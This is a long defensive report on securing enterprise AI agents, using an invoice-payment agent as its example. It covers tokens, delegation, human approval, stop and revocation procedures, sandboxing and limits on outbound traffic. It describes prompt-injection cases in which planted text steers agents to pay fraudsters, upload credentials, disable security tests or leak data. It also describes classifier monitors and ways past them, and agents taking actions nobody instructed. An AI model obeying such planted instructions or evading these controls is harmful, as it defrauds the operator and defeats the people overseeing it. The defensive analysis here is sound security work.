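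Bearer tokens have the same weakness as API keys. A sender-constrained token, however, works only with its holder's private key. Under one such scheme, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the caller signs a fresh proof for each request. Fisher says this can mitigate many cases of token theft. It does not protect against planted instructions, because an agent that follows one is still the token's rightful holder.

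The last condition protects against an agent that reveals its own credentials. Familusi and colleagues describe a file that tells a coding agent to upload a login key. The upload fails because the workspace contains no key and the network route is blocked. A broker that the agent can't access holds the credential and adds it to each approved outgoing request. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter version called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A custodian checks that approval and carries out the matching operation itself, so the agent never has a credential it could use for something else.

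### Delegation across several agents

Existing standards are enough for the single delegation from the invoice agent to the attachment reader, because the company's own authorization server can issue both tokens and compare them.

Longer chains of internal calls tend to lose information. The payment system may call a currency service, which calls a bank connector, and the request that reaches the connector may identify only the currency service. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token that carries the user's identity, the calling program's identity and the authorization context along the whole chain. The token works only within one trusted domain. An OAuth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted the specification, which was still a draft in March. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes extra fields for runs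 that involve agents, and it was also a draft in October.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, explain that the token exchange standard lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain, but only for information. The standard has no rules for preserving that list from one exchange to the next or for validating it. Their draft defines six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether anyone can verify it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, identifies a more basic gap in that different kinds of token have no consistent way to describe an agent that acts for someone else.

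Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, don't need the central server. The holder can add restrictions to a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer, and the recipient can't remove those restrictions. This suits attenuation, since a main agent could immediately create a read-only token for its attachment reader. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes withdrawing a token that agents have already passed along as a largely unsolved problem. The cryptography also guarantees only that later tokens are no broader than the first. If a model chose the first scope badly, every delegate inherits part of that mistake.

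Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that proposals for enforced attenuation, and for signatures from both parties at each step, had not reached production for chains that cross organisations. The drafts since then don't change that. A company that works with a supplier's agent therefore can't verify a long chain and shouldn't rely on one. The Coalition advises such a company to restrict at least the scope and lifetime of the access it delegates, which it can do without the supplier's cooperation.

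### Whether a company can fix the scope in advance

The intersection rule works only if someone can write down *T*. For invoice 8841 this is easy, because the purchase order contains the supplier and the amount. But suppose Alice asks the agent to find out why a supplier keeps complaining about late payment. The explanation may be in the invoices, the bank records or a colleague's email, or the supplier may have made a mistake, and nobody knows in advance which records the agent will need.

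The advantage of fixed policies is that people can read and test them, and they give the same answer each time. Familusi and colleagues want a company to define capability profiles centrally for each team or type of use, and to prevent agents from choosing or editing their own. If a task needs more access, the agent can request a temporary extension, which someone has to grant and which expires automatically. The weakness is that a profile for "accounts work" has to cover every task in accounts, so it caps the agent's overall access but will be too broad for most individual tasks.

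Tran and colleagues object that some decisions don't fit static rules, however carefully a company writes them. A rule that blocks unapproved services can't easily stop an agent from telling an approved service too much. For example, medical details may be appropriate in a health application but not in a restaurant booking. They still want fixed rules wherever the answer is clear, and would use a separate "semantic engine" only for requests that depend on context.

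Several research systems take a middle course and derive the policy from the task. Zhou and Zhang describe Conseca, which generates a policy from context that its designers have marked as trusted, and Progent, which requires approval before a policy can expand. For Alice's agent, this would mean setting the limits from her request and the purchase order before any agent opens the attachment, so an instruction in the attachment would come too late to affect them. A model might help write the limits and might do it badly, but an outsider could not easily influence it.

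For open-ended tasks, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising the agent in stages. It first gets limited access to explore, then separately requests whatever access its plan requires. Alice's agent could read this supplier's invoices and payment history, report what it found, and ask before opening a colleague's email. This works reasonably well, but less so where reading itself can do harm, as in a personnel department.

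### The "Beyond Zero" proposal

Google's security staff have proposed making more of the access decision at run time. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) extends Google's 2014 BeyondCorp model, which based access on the user's identity and device and treated each application as the boundary. The new model would decide separately on each action and each piece of data. Fixed policies would form a "floor". Above it, an AI reasoning engine would allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, based on who is asking, what they are working on, how sensitive the data is and what they have done recently. A challenge might require a written justification, the touch of a security key or a manager's approval.

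Speed is a large part of the design problem. Valente and Zalewski write that tens of millions of machine actions per second strain Google's older infrastructure, and a large model can't evaluate each one while the user waits. Most of the AI work would therefore happen beforehand. Models would convert personnel, project and document records into labels, such as a document's sensitivity or an employee's current assignments. Fast rules would apply the labels at access time, and slower analysis for suspicious patterns would follow.

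The main example is SalesGenie, an agent that tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp allows this because the agent and its user both have valid identities and permission to read sales reports. The new system takes into account the document's confidentiality and the fact that the user works only on financial-services accounts in the north-eastern United States. It requires the user to confirm that the request was intentional, and then to get approval from the team that owns the document. When the user fails both challenges, the system restricts the user's access.

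The example is a good argument for deciding access document by document, but a weaker one for run-time judgement. A fixed policy triggers the challenges by requiring a matching work assignment for highly confidential data. The AI contributed mainly at an earlier stage, by labelling the document and recording the assignment. The intersection rule would also have blocked the request, since a task to read sales reports doesn't include a strategy document. The slower analysis adds more, because it might detect a pattern across many accesses that are each permitted. Valente and Zalewski present a vision and report no measurements, so it is unclear how often the engine would be right.

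### The risk of letting a model decide

A model that decides on access can be manipulated by planted text, like any supervising model. Tran and colleagues put their semantic engine outside the agent to reduce this risk, but concede that an attacker could still get it to authorise a forbidden action by manipulating the context the agent supplies. In the invoice case, the engine might accept the new bank account because the same email contains a convincing letter in the supplier's name, whereas the letter would not affect a fixed rule that compares the two account numbers.

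Preparing labels in advance helps, but it adds the risk that a wrong label goes unnoticed. If a model labels a strategy document as routine, the rule for confidential data never applies to it, and the system reports no error. An attacker who can edit a document or a work assignment may be able to change the label without having to attack the access check. However, reviewers can inspect stored labels before anyone relies on them, which they can't do with a judgement that a model makes on the spot.

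The access an attacker can gain by fooling the model depends on whether the model can only restrict access or can also extend it. Let *J* be the set of actions that the model accepts. If the system permits only *E* ∩ *J*, an attacker who completely fools the model gets no more than *E*, which the fixed rules already allowed. Kaul and colleagues combine their checks in this way. The most restrictive result applies, and no check can loosen a limit set by another. If the model can add actions to *E*, its mistakes can permit actions that the fixed rules did not allow.

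Valente and Zalewski aren't entirely clear on whether the reasoning engine can only restrict an agent's access or can also expand it. They describe the engine as a layer that adds friction above fixed policies, which would make it purely restrictive. But they also write that an agent's "access bubble" would grow as well as shrink with the needs of the moment, and they expect a mature engine to waive some security-key checks when the risk looks low. The two descriptions are compatible if the fixed policies limit how large the bubble can get, and a company that adopts the model should make sure they do.

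A purely restrictive model will still sometimes block legitimate work, and an attacker may be able to provoke refusals deliberately, for instance by adding suspicious text to a competitor's invoices. Alice's company can tolerate a delayed invoice. A wrong refusal would matter much more at a hospital that used the same design for access to patient records, so the hospital might prefer a fixed rule that grants a doctor access, followed by a review.

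## Human approval, stopping and revocation

A payment made by the invoice agent can satisfy every access rule and still be wrong. People can approve or refuse an action before it takes effect, and they can stop the agent and revoke its access after something goes wrong. Approval needs people's attention every working day, and stopping the agent depends on preparation that seems pointless until there is an incident.

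### What approval requires

The operator must ensure that certain actions don't take effect until someone independent of the agent has seen the specific action and approved it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could plant an instruction that makes it treat a payment to a fraudster as routine and skip the review.

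The agent may still ask for approval of actions that aren't on the list. The agencies recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. Allowing these extra requests is safe because a manipulated model could skip them but couldn't remove payments from the list.

Item AUT-05 of *Agent Baseline*, by Familusi and colleagues, also includes the condition about the specific action. For invoice 8841, Alice should see the supplier, the amount and the account number, and the payment system should then make exactly that payment. The screen should take these details from the payment request, because a model following a planted instruction may describe the payment wrongly. A tester can have Alice approve a payment of 1,200 euros, then change the account number before the payment runs and check that the system refuses it. The tester should also try to use the same approval twice.

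An agent that works in Alice's browser might be able to click the approval button, so approval needs something the agent can't supply, such as the touch of a physical security key. Familusi and colleagues list this kind of renewed proof and requests for extra access as separate items from approval, though a user might see all three as the same pop-up.

| Item | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
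| Independent approval (AUT-05) | The agent has the authority, but the action is above its approved level of autonomy or impact | A manager approves a payment of 4,000 euros |
| Step-up verification (AUT-07) | The action is within the agent's limits, but is too risky for the current login to be sufficient proof | Alice touches her security key before a large batch starts |
| Just-in-time elevation (AUT-08) | The agent's current authority doesn't cover the action | The agent asks to read one colleague's email for an hour |

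If the company uses the same "allow" button for all three, Alice may not notice that the last one gives the agent new access.

### Consent fatigue

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve every high-impact action. They suggest checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (anything that leaves the agent's environment over the network). They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Deletions are rare enough for a person to review each one, but an agent that looks up suppliers online sends something out at almost every step. If an agent acts every 10 seconds and each action needs approval, someone will receive 360 requests an hour.

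Fisher warns that relying on people this heavily causes consent fatigue. The NIST post compares it to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who already has a password sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. Users of an agent that asks too often similarly learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. The habit may be harder to break with agents because nearly all of their requests are legitimate, whereas an unexpected login request is suspicious.

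Familusi and colleagues describe how this happens with coding agents. At first the agent asks before it reads a folder or runs a command. The developer gets annoyed, permanently permits common commands, widens the agent's access to files, and may eventually turn the sandbox off. Even an attentive developer has trouble judging these prompts, because they show the command but not what the code will touch when it runs. Alice learns very little from a request to run a script called "match invoices".

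Careless approvals also make the records less reliable. If Alice clicks "allow" on a fraudulent payment, the log shows that she approved it, although she may not have read it. Fisher argues that this undermines the accountability approval was supposed to provide. It could also lead a manager to blame Alice for a decision that the system's design had made almost automatic.

The warnings about fatigue rest on experience and analogy, and neither Fisher nor Familusi and colleagues give approval rates. A rate alone would be hard to interpret. If Alice approves 99% of payments, the agent may be very accurate, or she may have stopped reading them. Her company could learn more by adding deliberately wrong payments to the queue, blocking them from going through, and counting how many she catches. If she catches 6 out of 20, the company shouldn't treat her approval as its main protection against fraud.

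### Ways to ask less often

The simplest remedy is to require approval only for actions that matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the invoice agent, reading a purchase order needs no approval. Anyone can delete a draft payment, but a completed bank transfer is much harder to recover. A change to a supplier's bank details moves no money itself, so a threshold based only on payment amount would miss it. It should still need approval because it can misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

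Amount thresholds are also easy to get around. If payments above 5,000 euros need approval, an attacker can split 20,000 euros into five payments of 4,000. The payment system should also apply the threshold to the total paid to each supplier over a day or a week.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several AI agents approve the action instead of a person. This may catch random mistakes, but it is weak protection against prompt injection if the agents use the same model and read the same invoice, since one planted instruction could fool them all.

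Another remedy is the "flight plan", which Fisher reports AI providers are working on. It lets a person approve an agent's intended actions in advance, which reduces the number of prompts. Alice might approve a plan to pay 14 listed invoices, to the accounts on record, for a total of 23,400 euros. She makes one decision instead of 14 and can see the batch as a whole. The plan has to specify the payees and amounts, because approval of "pay this week's invoices" isn't approval of any specific payment. Software outside the model also has to enforce the plan. Otherwise an instruction in the ninth invoice could change what the agent does after Alice has approved it.

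AUT-05 also accepts approval by fixed software rules, so automated checks can do some of the approving. Familusi and colleagues ask companies to use both fixed rules and AI to validate the proposed result of a high-impact or irreversible action before it becomes final. Unlike Alice, a rule that compares account numbers is as reliable on the thousandth invoice as on the first.

It makes sense to run the fixed checks first and send people only the payments that rules can't settle, such as one that depends on a supplier's letter about a new bank account. If the letter is forged, an approver who sees nothing else is in much the same position as the agent. Approval helps when the person can find out something the agent couldn't, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. An agent that runs at two in the morning will often get no reply to a request, so the system should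 treat no reply as a refusal.

### What survives when the process ends

Ending a misbehaving agent's process (the running program) stops the visible agent but leaves other things working, such as its access tokens. Familusi and colleagues give the example of an agent that an attacker has tricked into sending out data with a valid token. Deleting the container (the isolated environment in which the agent runs) does not revoke the token, which still works elsewhere.

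At Alice's company, at least four things could survive:

- Queued jobs. The scheduler may start the next batch in a new process a few minutes later.
- Live tokens and sessions. Anyone who has obtained a usable one can continue without the agent.
- Sub-agents. The attachment reader may run in a separate process and still be working.
- Shared components. If a malicious skill file caused the problem, the Lyon office's agent may have loaded the same file.

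Disabling an account or revoking a token may not end an attacker's access either. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026), a security newsletter article, explains that a whole chain of systems may accept the token, so the attacker can still have access elsewhere. For example, an application may check the token once and then start its own session, which continues after the token is revoked. The problem isn't specific to agents. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST issued final guidance on protecting such tokens (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*).

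The operator must be able to stop an agent, prevent it from starting new work, and end all the access its runs created, within a time limit based on the harm the agent could cause. To test this, the company can start a run with a queued job, a sub-agent and an open session at the bank, give the stop command, and then try to use each one.

### The order of work

Familusi and colleagues want each agent to have a stop procedure planned in advance, because people who improvise during an incident will miss something. The first step is to block new jobs at their source. If the company halts the agent before blocking the scheduler, the scheduler may start another copy.

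Next, the company halts the runs in progress, including those of sub-agents. If a halt leaves a payment half finished, the payment system should hold it, as it would after a timeout, until someone has checked with the bank.

The company then revokes credentials, permissions and sessions along the delegation chain. It starts with the token for the affected run and follows the records to everything that token helped to create, such as the attachment reader's token and the session at the bank. It can do this only if it recorded each delegation when it happened. Some outside systems may not respond to revocation, in which case the company has to wait for short-lived credentials to expire.

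The next step is quarantine. Security teams traditionally isolate a computer, disable an account or block a known malicious file. With agents, the source of the trouble is often a shared component, such as a skill file, a tool server or a version of a model. Deleting one copy of a skill file achieves little if anyone can copy it back into the folder. The company needs to find every agent and pending job that uses the component, and block the component everywhere agents can load it.

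The company also has to preserve evidence. Many companies delete an agent's working environment after each run so that nothing harmful carries over, which is good security but can destroy evidence. The stop procedure should suspend that deletion and take a snapshot of the agent's files. Investigators can then use the run's identifier to find the payments and records the run affected.

Finally, essential work has to continue when an agent is stopped. Familusi and colleagues compare an agent to a worker because the agent, not the platform it runs on, has the ability to do the job. If Alice's agent stops, the invoices still fall due. When the company registers an agent, it should decide whether the work needs a fallback, which could be older automation or a written manual procedure. In Alice's case, staff could match the most urgent invoices by hand. They need to practise occasionally, since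 people who haven't matched an invoice for two years will be slow at it.

The company may instead want to move the agent to a clean platform. It then has to transfer the agent's identity and authority without also transferring whatever caused the incident. Familusi and colleagues consider this the harder problem. The agent's stored memory is an obvious risk because it may still contain the planted instruction.

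Much of this depends on preparation. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises companies to list an AI system's keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. Saul also advises them to draw up a decision tree that covers what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

### US guidance on agents that act without instructions

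In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which covers agents that misbehave without any attacker. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies write that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for AI model tests.

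The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An unauthorised financial transaction can qualify. An incident caused mainly by prompt injection doesn't, because the agencies treat an attacker's instruction as an instruction. This distinction is useful for research into why agents misbehave, but in the first few minutes nobody at Alice's company will know why the agent is paying the wrong people, so the stop procedure has to work whether or not prompt injection is the main cause.

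NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to write down how they will respond to defined scenarios and to build infrastructure that carries out those responses automatically. They also call for mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent, and for drills in using them. Near misses can also reveal weak controls before an incident does.

The agencies' list puts collecting evidence before shutting down the activity, the reverse of the order in *Agent Baseline*. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises the two practices as a sequence, but the agencies say organisations should apply all ten practices continuously, so the numbering probably doesn't set an order. Researchers may have good reason to watch an agent a little longer if it is in a sealed test environment, but a company whose agent is sending money to a stranger should stop it first, in a way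 that keeps the evidence. The agencies want the organisation to verify and strengthen its containment before the agent resumes work.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. Its practices include coordinating with affected parties and creating a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but they are voluntary. A reporting channel would also help Alice's company, because an unpaid supplier may notice a misdirected payment before anyone in accounts does.

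### How many actions get through

The number of actions an agent can take before it loses access depends on how quickly the company notices the problem, how long the access lasts after that, and how fast the agent works. Let *D* be the detection time, *R* the time from detection until access ends, and *s* the time between actions. The maximum number of actions is

*N* = (*D* + *R*) / *s*

As an illustration, suppose detection takes 4 minutes and the agent acts every 10 seconds. Suppose also that the company lets the agent pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros by itself, and that every action is a payment for the full amount. The company issues no new tokens after detection, but the agent may have received one just before, so without revocation *R* can be as long as a token's full lifetime.

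| Arrangement | *D* + *R* in seconds | Maximum actions | Maximum loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no revocation | 240 + 3,600 | 384 | 1,920,000 |
| 5-minute token, no revocation | 240 + 300 | 54 | 270,000 |
| Revocation that takes effect in 30 seconds | 240 + 30 | 27 | 135,000 |

These figures are worst cases. If detection is equally likely at any point in a token's life, a 60-minute token has 30 minutes left on average, and the agent takes 204 actions instead of 384. But the formula covers only one agent, and three agents working at the same speed could take 81 actions even with 30-second revocation.

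The best improvement depends on the controls the company already has. With 60-minute tokens and no revocation, halving the detection time prevents only 12 of the 384 actions, so the company should shorten the tokens or add revocation. Once revocation takes 30 seconds, 24 of the 27 actions happen before anyone notices the problem, so halving the detection time would prevent 12 actions, while making revocation instant would prevent only three.

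Familusi and colleagues recommend setting the revocation period according to the worst-case impact, but sometimes no period is short enough. If Alice's company can tolerate a loss of 100,000 euros, it can afford 20 of these payments. The agent can make them in 200 seconds, and detection alone takes 240, so the company would have to limit total spending, require approval or slow the agent down. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits partly to disrupt malicious activity. At one payment a minute, no more than five would get through in the 270 seconds before revocation takes effect, and few accounts departments need to pay invoices faster than that.

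### Responses short of a stop

Familusi and colleagues argue that stopping an agent at every alert "turns every anomaly into an outage", and they treat a stop as the last of several graded responses. When stops are frequent, staff also learn to ignore alerts or switch them off, much as they learn to click "allow" when prompts are frequent. An attacker who learned what triggers a stop could use it to shut down a company's payments.

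The mildest response is a refusal that includes a reason. An agent that is refused without a reason may retry or look for another route, because it still has a goal. The payment system could instead reply that the account number doesn't match the supplier's record and that the supplier-records team has to review any change. The agent can then refer the invoice to that team and continue with the others. These replies should cover only security requirements and shouldn't direct the agent's work. An attacker may learn something about the rules from them, so the rules have to work even when the attacker knows them. If the agent ignores several refusals, that is a reason to escalate.

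The next grade reduces the agent's authority but lets it keep working. For example, the payment system could stop accepting payments from the agent but still let it read invoices and match them to purchase orders while a person investigates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Leaving read access in place is a poor choice if the agent may be leaking data, because it could keep leaking what it reads.

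The argument for stopping first is that a graded response takes time. In the example above, every minute spent considering a milder measure allows six more payments. Familusi and colleagues accept that a company should stop the agent, revoke its access and quarantine the component whenever a milder response would leave an unacceptable risk. The risk will often be unacceptable when the company can't recover the money.

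However, automatically reducing an agent's authority can be as fast as revocation. If the payment system stops accepting the agent's payments within 30 seconds of an alert, still no more than 27 payments get through, and the matching work continues. Because a false alarm then does little harm, the company can also act on weaker signals. If that reduces the detection time from 4 minutes to 1, no more than nine payments get through.

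## Boundaries: limits enforced outside the model

A boundary is a limit that holds whatever the model outputs, such as a payment system's refusal of any payment above 5,000 euros. The same limit written in the agent's instructions is not a boundary, because the model might not follow it. If the invoice agent misbehaves, only the limits already in force restrain it until somebody notices.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The code repository contains text telling the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. OpenAI considers instructions alone a weak defence. Rules in the repository should block both changes, and the agent should be able to propose a fix but not merge it. OpenAI also warns against treating a harness as a sandbox, because a harness may add restrictions but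 isolation depends on the environment in which it runs.

A company can find out which of its limits are boundaries by bypassing the model and attempting actions that should be blocked. OpenAI calls the damage that remains possible the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision. For an agent that can only prepare payments, this is a bad draft payment, plus any information the agent has sent out before that decision.

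### What the boundary has to enforce

The published guidance supports five requirements, each of which a company can test.

| The operator must ensure that | Test on the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Code the agent runs cannot reach the host machine or other tasks | Leave a marked file in Alice's run and look for it from a colleague's |
| Data leaves only by approved routes | Send a harmless message to an unlisted address |
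| The agent cannot reach any credentials | Search the environment's files, memory and settings |
| Each run has a ceiling on time and computing resources | Start a task that never finishes |
| The agent cannot change the policy it runs under | Try to edit the policy from inside the environment |

Isolation matters because agents routinely write and run code that nobody has reviewed. Familusi and colleagues point out that agents do their work by running arbitrary code outside policy, which would be a security breach in ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase the record of its actions.

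Anthropic points out that keeping credentials out of the environment protects them whether the threat is a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path to its goal.

Resource limits protect against "sponge" attacks, in which an attacker's input makes the system use up its memory, computing power or paid calls to other services. The Five Eyes agencies also describe systems running short of resources without an attacker, when agents keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks. A limit stops such a run, but one set too low will also interrupt legitimate work, such as processing a long batch of invoices.

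Familusi and colleagues extend the last requirement to ordinary users, who shouldn't be able to weaken the policy either. They also want one policy to apply wherever the task runs. A task might start on a laptop, continue in a vendor's workspace and finish in the company's cloud, and the risk is greatest where enforcement is weakest.

### One run in a disposable environment

A company can meet most of these requirements by giving each run its own environment and destroying it afterwards. Suppose Alice starts her Tuesday batch of invoices.

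The platform first looks up the capability profile for invoice matching. The profile might allow one working folder, two processors, 20 minutes of running time, and connections to the mailbox, the purchase-order database and the payment system. The security team controls who may use each profile, because teams otherwise gradually move to the broadest one.

The platform then creates the environment from an approved template, which applies the profile and the run's identity. If the platform can't verify where the policy came from, the environment doesn't start. Familusi and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of ready environments so that the approved route stays fast.

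Inside the environment, the agent can work without asking permission for each command. If a supplier sends an oddly formatted spreadsheet, the attachment reader can write and run a script to parse it, because the script can access only what the profile allows. To read a purchase order, the main agent sends a request with a meaningless placeholder in place of a credential. The credential broker checks the run and the request, then replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential.

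An agent's results pass through a gate that checks them before they leave. Familusi and colleagues explain that this exit needs so much attention because planted text steers the model into writing code, and the code then carries out the harmful action. A filter on incoming text may therefore never receive anything that resembles that action. For a coding agent, the gate is the same testing and review that human work goes through. For the invoice agent, it can be a form with fields for the supplier record, invoice number, amount and due date that rejects any entry that doesn't match a purchase order.

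Finally, the platform saves a snapshot if investigators may need one, then destroys the environment. Any notes the agent keeps for later runs should also go through a gate.

The platform should also log every attempt it blocks, since blocked attempts are among the earliest signs of a poisoned input. The attachment reader needs no internet connection, so if it tries to open one, someone should look at the invoice it was reading.

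With a tight perimeter, Alice can also avoid many of the approval prompts that cause consent fatigue. Anthropic argues that such a perimeter lets a company relax its oversight, and it publishes a reference container so that its coding agent, Claude Code, can run without approval of each action.

### Containers, virtual machines and operating-system controls

Three common technologies can isolate a run. The isolation each one guarantees depends partly on the kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides what each program may use.

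| Technology | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system access controls | A program can open only the files and connections that its rules permit | The host's kernel and the accuracy of the rules |
| Container | A program has its own view of files, processes and network, with caps on memory and processor use | The host's kernel, which all containers on the machine share, and the container software |
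| Virtual machine | A program runs under a separate operating system and reaches the host only through virtual hardware | The hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines, and whatever the host chooses to share |

A container relies for isolation on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, so it falls well short of Anderson's condition that a security check be small enough to analyse completely. A hypervisor usually exposes less to the program inside, which is the main reason to prefer a virtual machine for files and code from strangers. However, virtual machines tend to need more memory and start more slowly than containers.

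Some products fall in between. gVisor gives a container a substitute kernel that handles most of the program's requests, so fewer reach the host's kernel. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reports that Anthropic uses gVisor for its Claude.ai chat service and Seatbelt, the access controls built into macOS, for Claude Code on a user's Mac.

None of these technologies can determine what the agent should have access to. If an engineer shares a folder of every supplier's contracts with a virtual machine, the agent can read them all even if the machine works perfectly. Alice's company could sensibly run the attachment reader in a virtual machine and the main agent in a container, as long as the main agent doesn't run code of its own.

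### Why egress is the hardest limit

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if there is a way to send it out, known as egress. A conventional service contacts a fixed set of addresses that its developers can list, but an agent chooses its destinations as it works, and a planted instruction can influence that choice. An agent asked to research new suppliers, for example, is useful largely because it can find websites that nobody thought to list.

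The channels an agent needs for work can also carry stolen data. Familusi and colleagues mention package installations, code uploads and calls to web services, as well as less obvious routes such as the system that looks up internet addresses. Data can leave even when uploads are blocked, because a request to read a web page sends an address, and the address can contain data.

A list of approved addresses is a fairly blunt control. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox says that the network filter restricts which domains programs can contact but doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic. An approved service may have many customers, including the attacker. wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude* reports that files left one of Anthropic's products through an approved address and arrived in an attacker's account. It says the company then added a proxy that accepts only the session token issued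 to the product's environment, so approval depends on the account as well as the address.

A proxy, a program that relays network requests, can be even more selective. It can let an agent read from a service but not write to it, or use only one folder. Another option is to have the agent choose from existing addresses instead of composing its own. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests this for a travel assistant, which could visit only links that trusted sources have returned. This closely resembles the payment tool that accepts a reference to a supplier record instead of an account number.

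Alice's company has an easier job than most because invoice matching needs only a few internal systems, but those systems communicate with the outside world. If the agent can send email, the mailbox needs its own rule, such as allowing replies only to addresses in the supplier records. Payments can also leak information, because a euro bank transfer can carry a free-text reference of up to 140 characters that the payee can read. A planted instruction could get the agent to put one supplier's prices in the reference on a payment to a competitor. The payment system can prevent this by filling in the invoice number itself.

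OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* shows how much a general-purpose product loses when it restricts egress. This optional ChatGPT setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables agent mode and deep research. OpenAI says the setting substantially reduces the risk of data theft through prompt injection but can't guarantee prevention, partly because connected apps may still provide a route. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For connected apps, OpenAI advises administrators to enable actions that change something only if they can confirm that an outsider won't see the effect.

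### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is named for the three capabilities that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may control, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker plants an instruction in the content, and the agent follows it, collecting the data and sending it to the attacker. Willison argues that users who mix tools from different sources can stay safe only by avoiding the combination entirely.

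Reviewing tools one at a time won't reveal the problem, because a mailbox reader, a customer database and a web browser may each be free of known flaws yet together complete the path. CON-02 in *Agent Baseline* therefore covers finding dangerous combinations and removing or constraining them. OpenAI adds another such combination, a command line with unrestricted egress, which can bypass higher-level controls.

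Meta's rule extends Willison's idea to cover changing things as well as stealing data. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval.

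Alice's agent has all three. It reads invoices from strangers, sees prices and bank details, and prepares payments. The company can't remove the agent's access to purchase orders, because the agent matches invoices against them. Accepting invoices only from known suppliers would help unless an attacker took over a supplier's mailbox. Requiring a person to release each payment is more promising, though it brings back the work that Alice wanted to hand over.

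The separate attachment reader also helps, though much less if it returns free text, which may include a planted instruction. Limiting it to an amount, a date and a choice from the list of known suppliers leaves almost no room for such an instruction. But the agent then loses some of the flexibility the company bought it for. A supplier's note that a delivery will come in two parts doesn't fit any of these fields, so a person has to handle that invoice.

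Useful agents can therefore avoid the trifecta when their work is narrow enough to fit a form. A personal assistant that reads email, knows its owner's files and sends replies mostly can't, because its purpose requires all three abilities. Meta concedes that its rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as background work where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The rule also permits an agent to combine untrusted input with the ability to act, which can cause harm even without private data. For example, the agent could fill in a web form and order unwanted goods.

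Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. He welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits are fixed rules that attackers can't override with clever prompts. In the same notes, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults don't protect robustly against determined attackers.

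Anthropic has taken a different approach with auto mode, which it made the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that instead of asking the user for permission, auto mode has a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) check each tool call. Willison reports two tests from the announcement. In one, 1,053 paid testers each received a clearly dangerous command among their usual permission requests. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. In the other, an outside firm made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded.

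The first result counts against Meta's fallback on human approval, at least when people approve commands all day. The second is impressive, but it covers 72 scenarios written before the attackers had much time to adapt. Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026). A classifier seems to supervise better than a tired person does but, like any supervising model, it isn't a boundary.

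### Approving components

The boundary around a run also depends on which components the agent can load. Familusi and colleagues want companies to record exactly what they approved, including a component's source, version, permissions, network connections and intended role. The record can include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash.

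Each time an agent loads a component, software outside the model compares it with the record and blocks anything unknown or altered. The check has to cover every source from which agents load components, including skill file folders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend an approved list of tools and versions. They warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of legitimate ones, and that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

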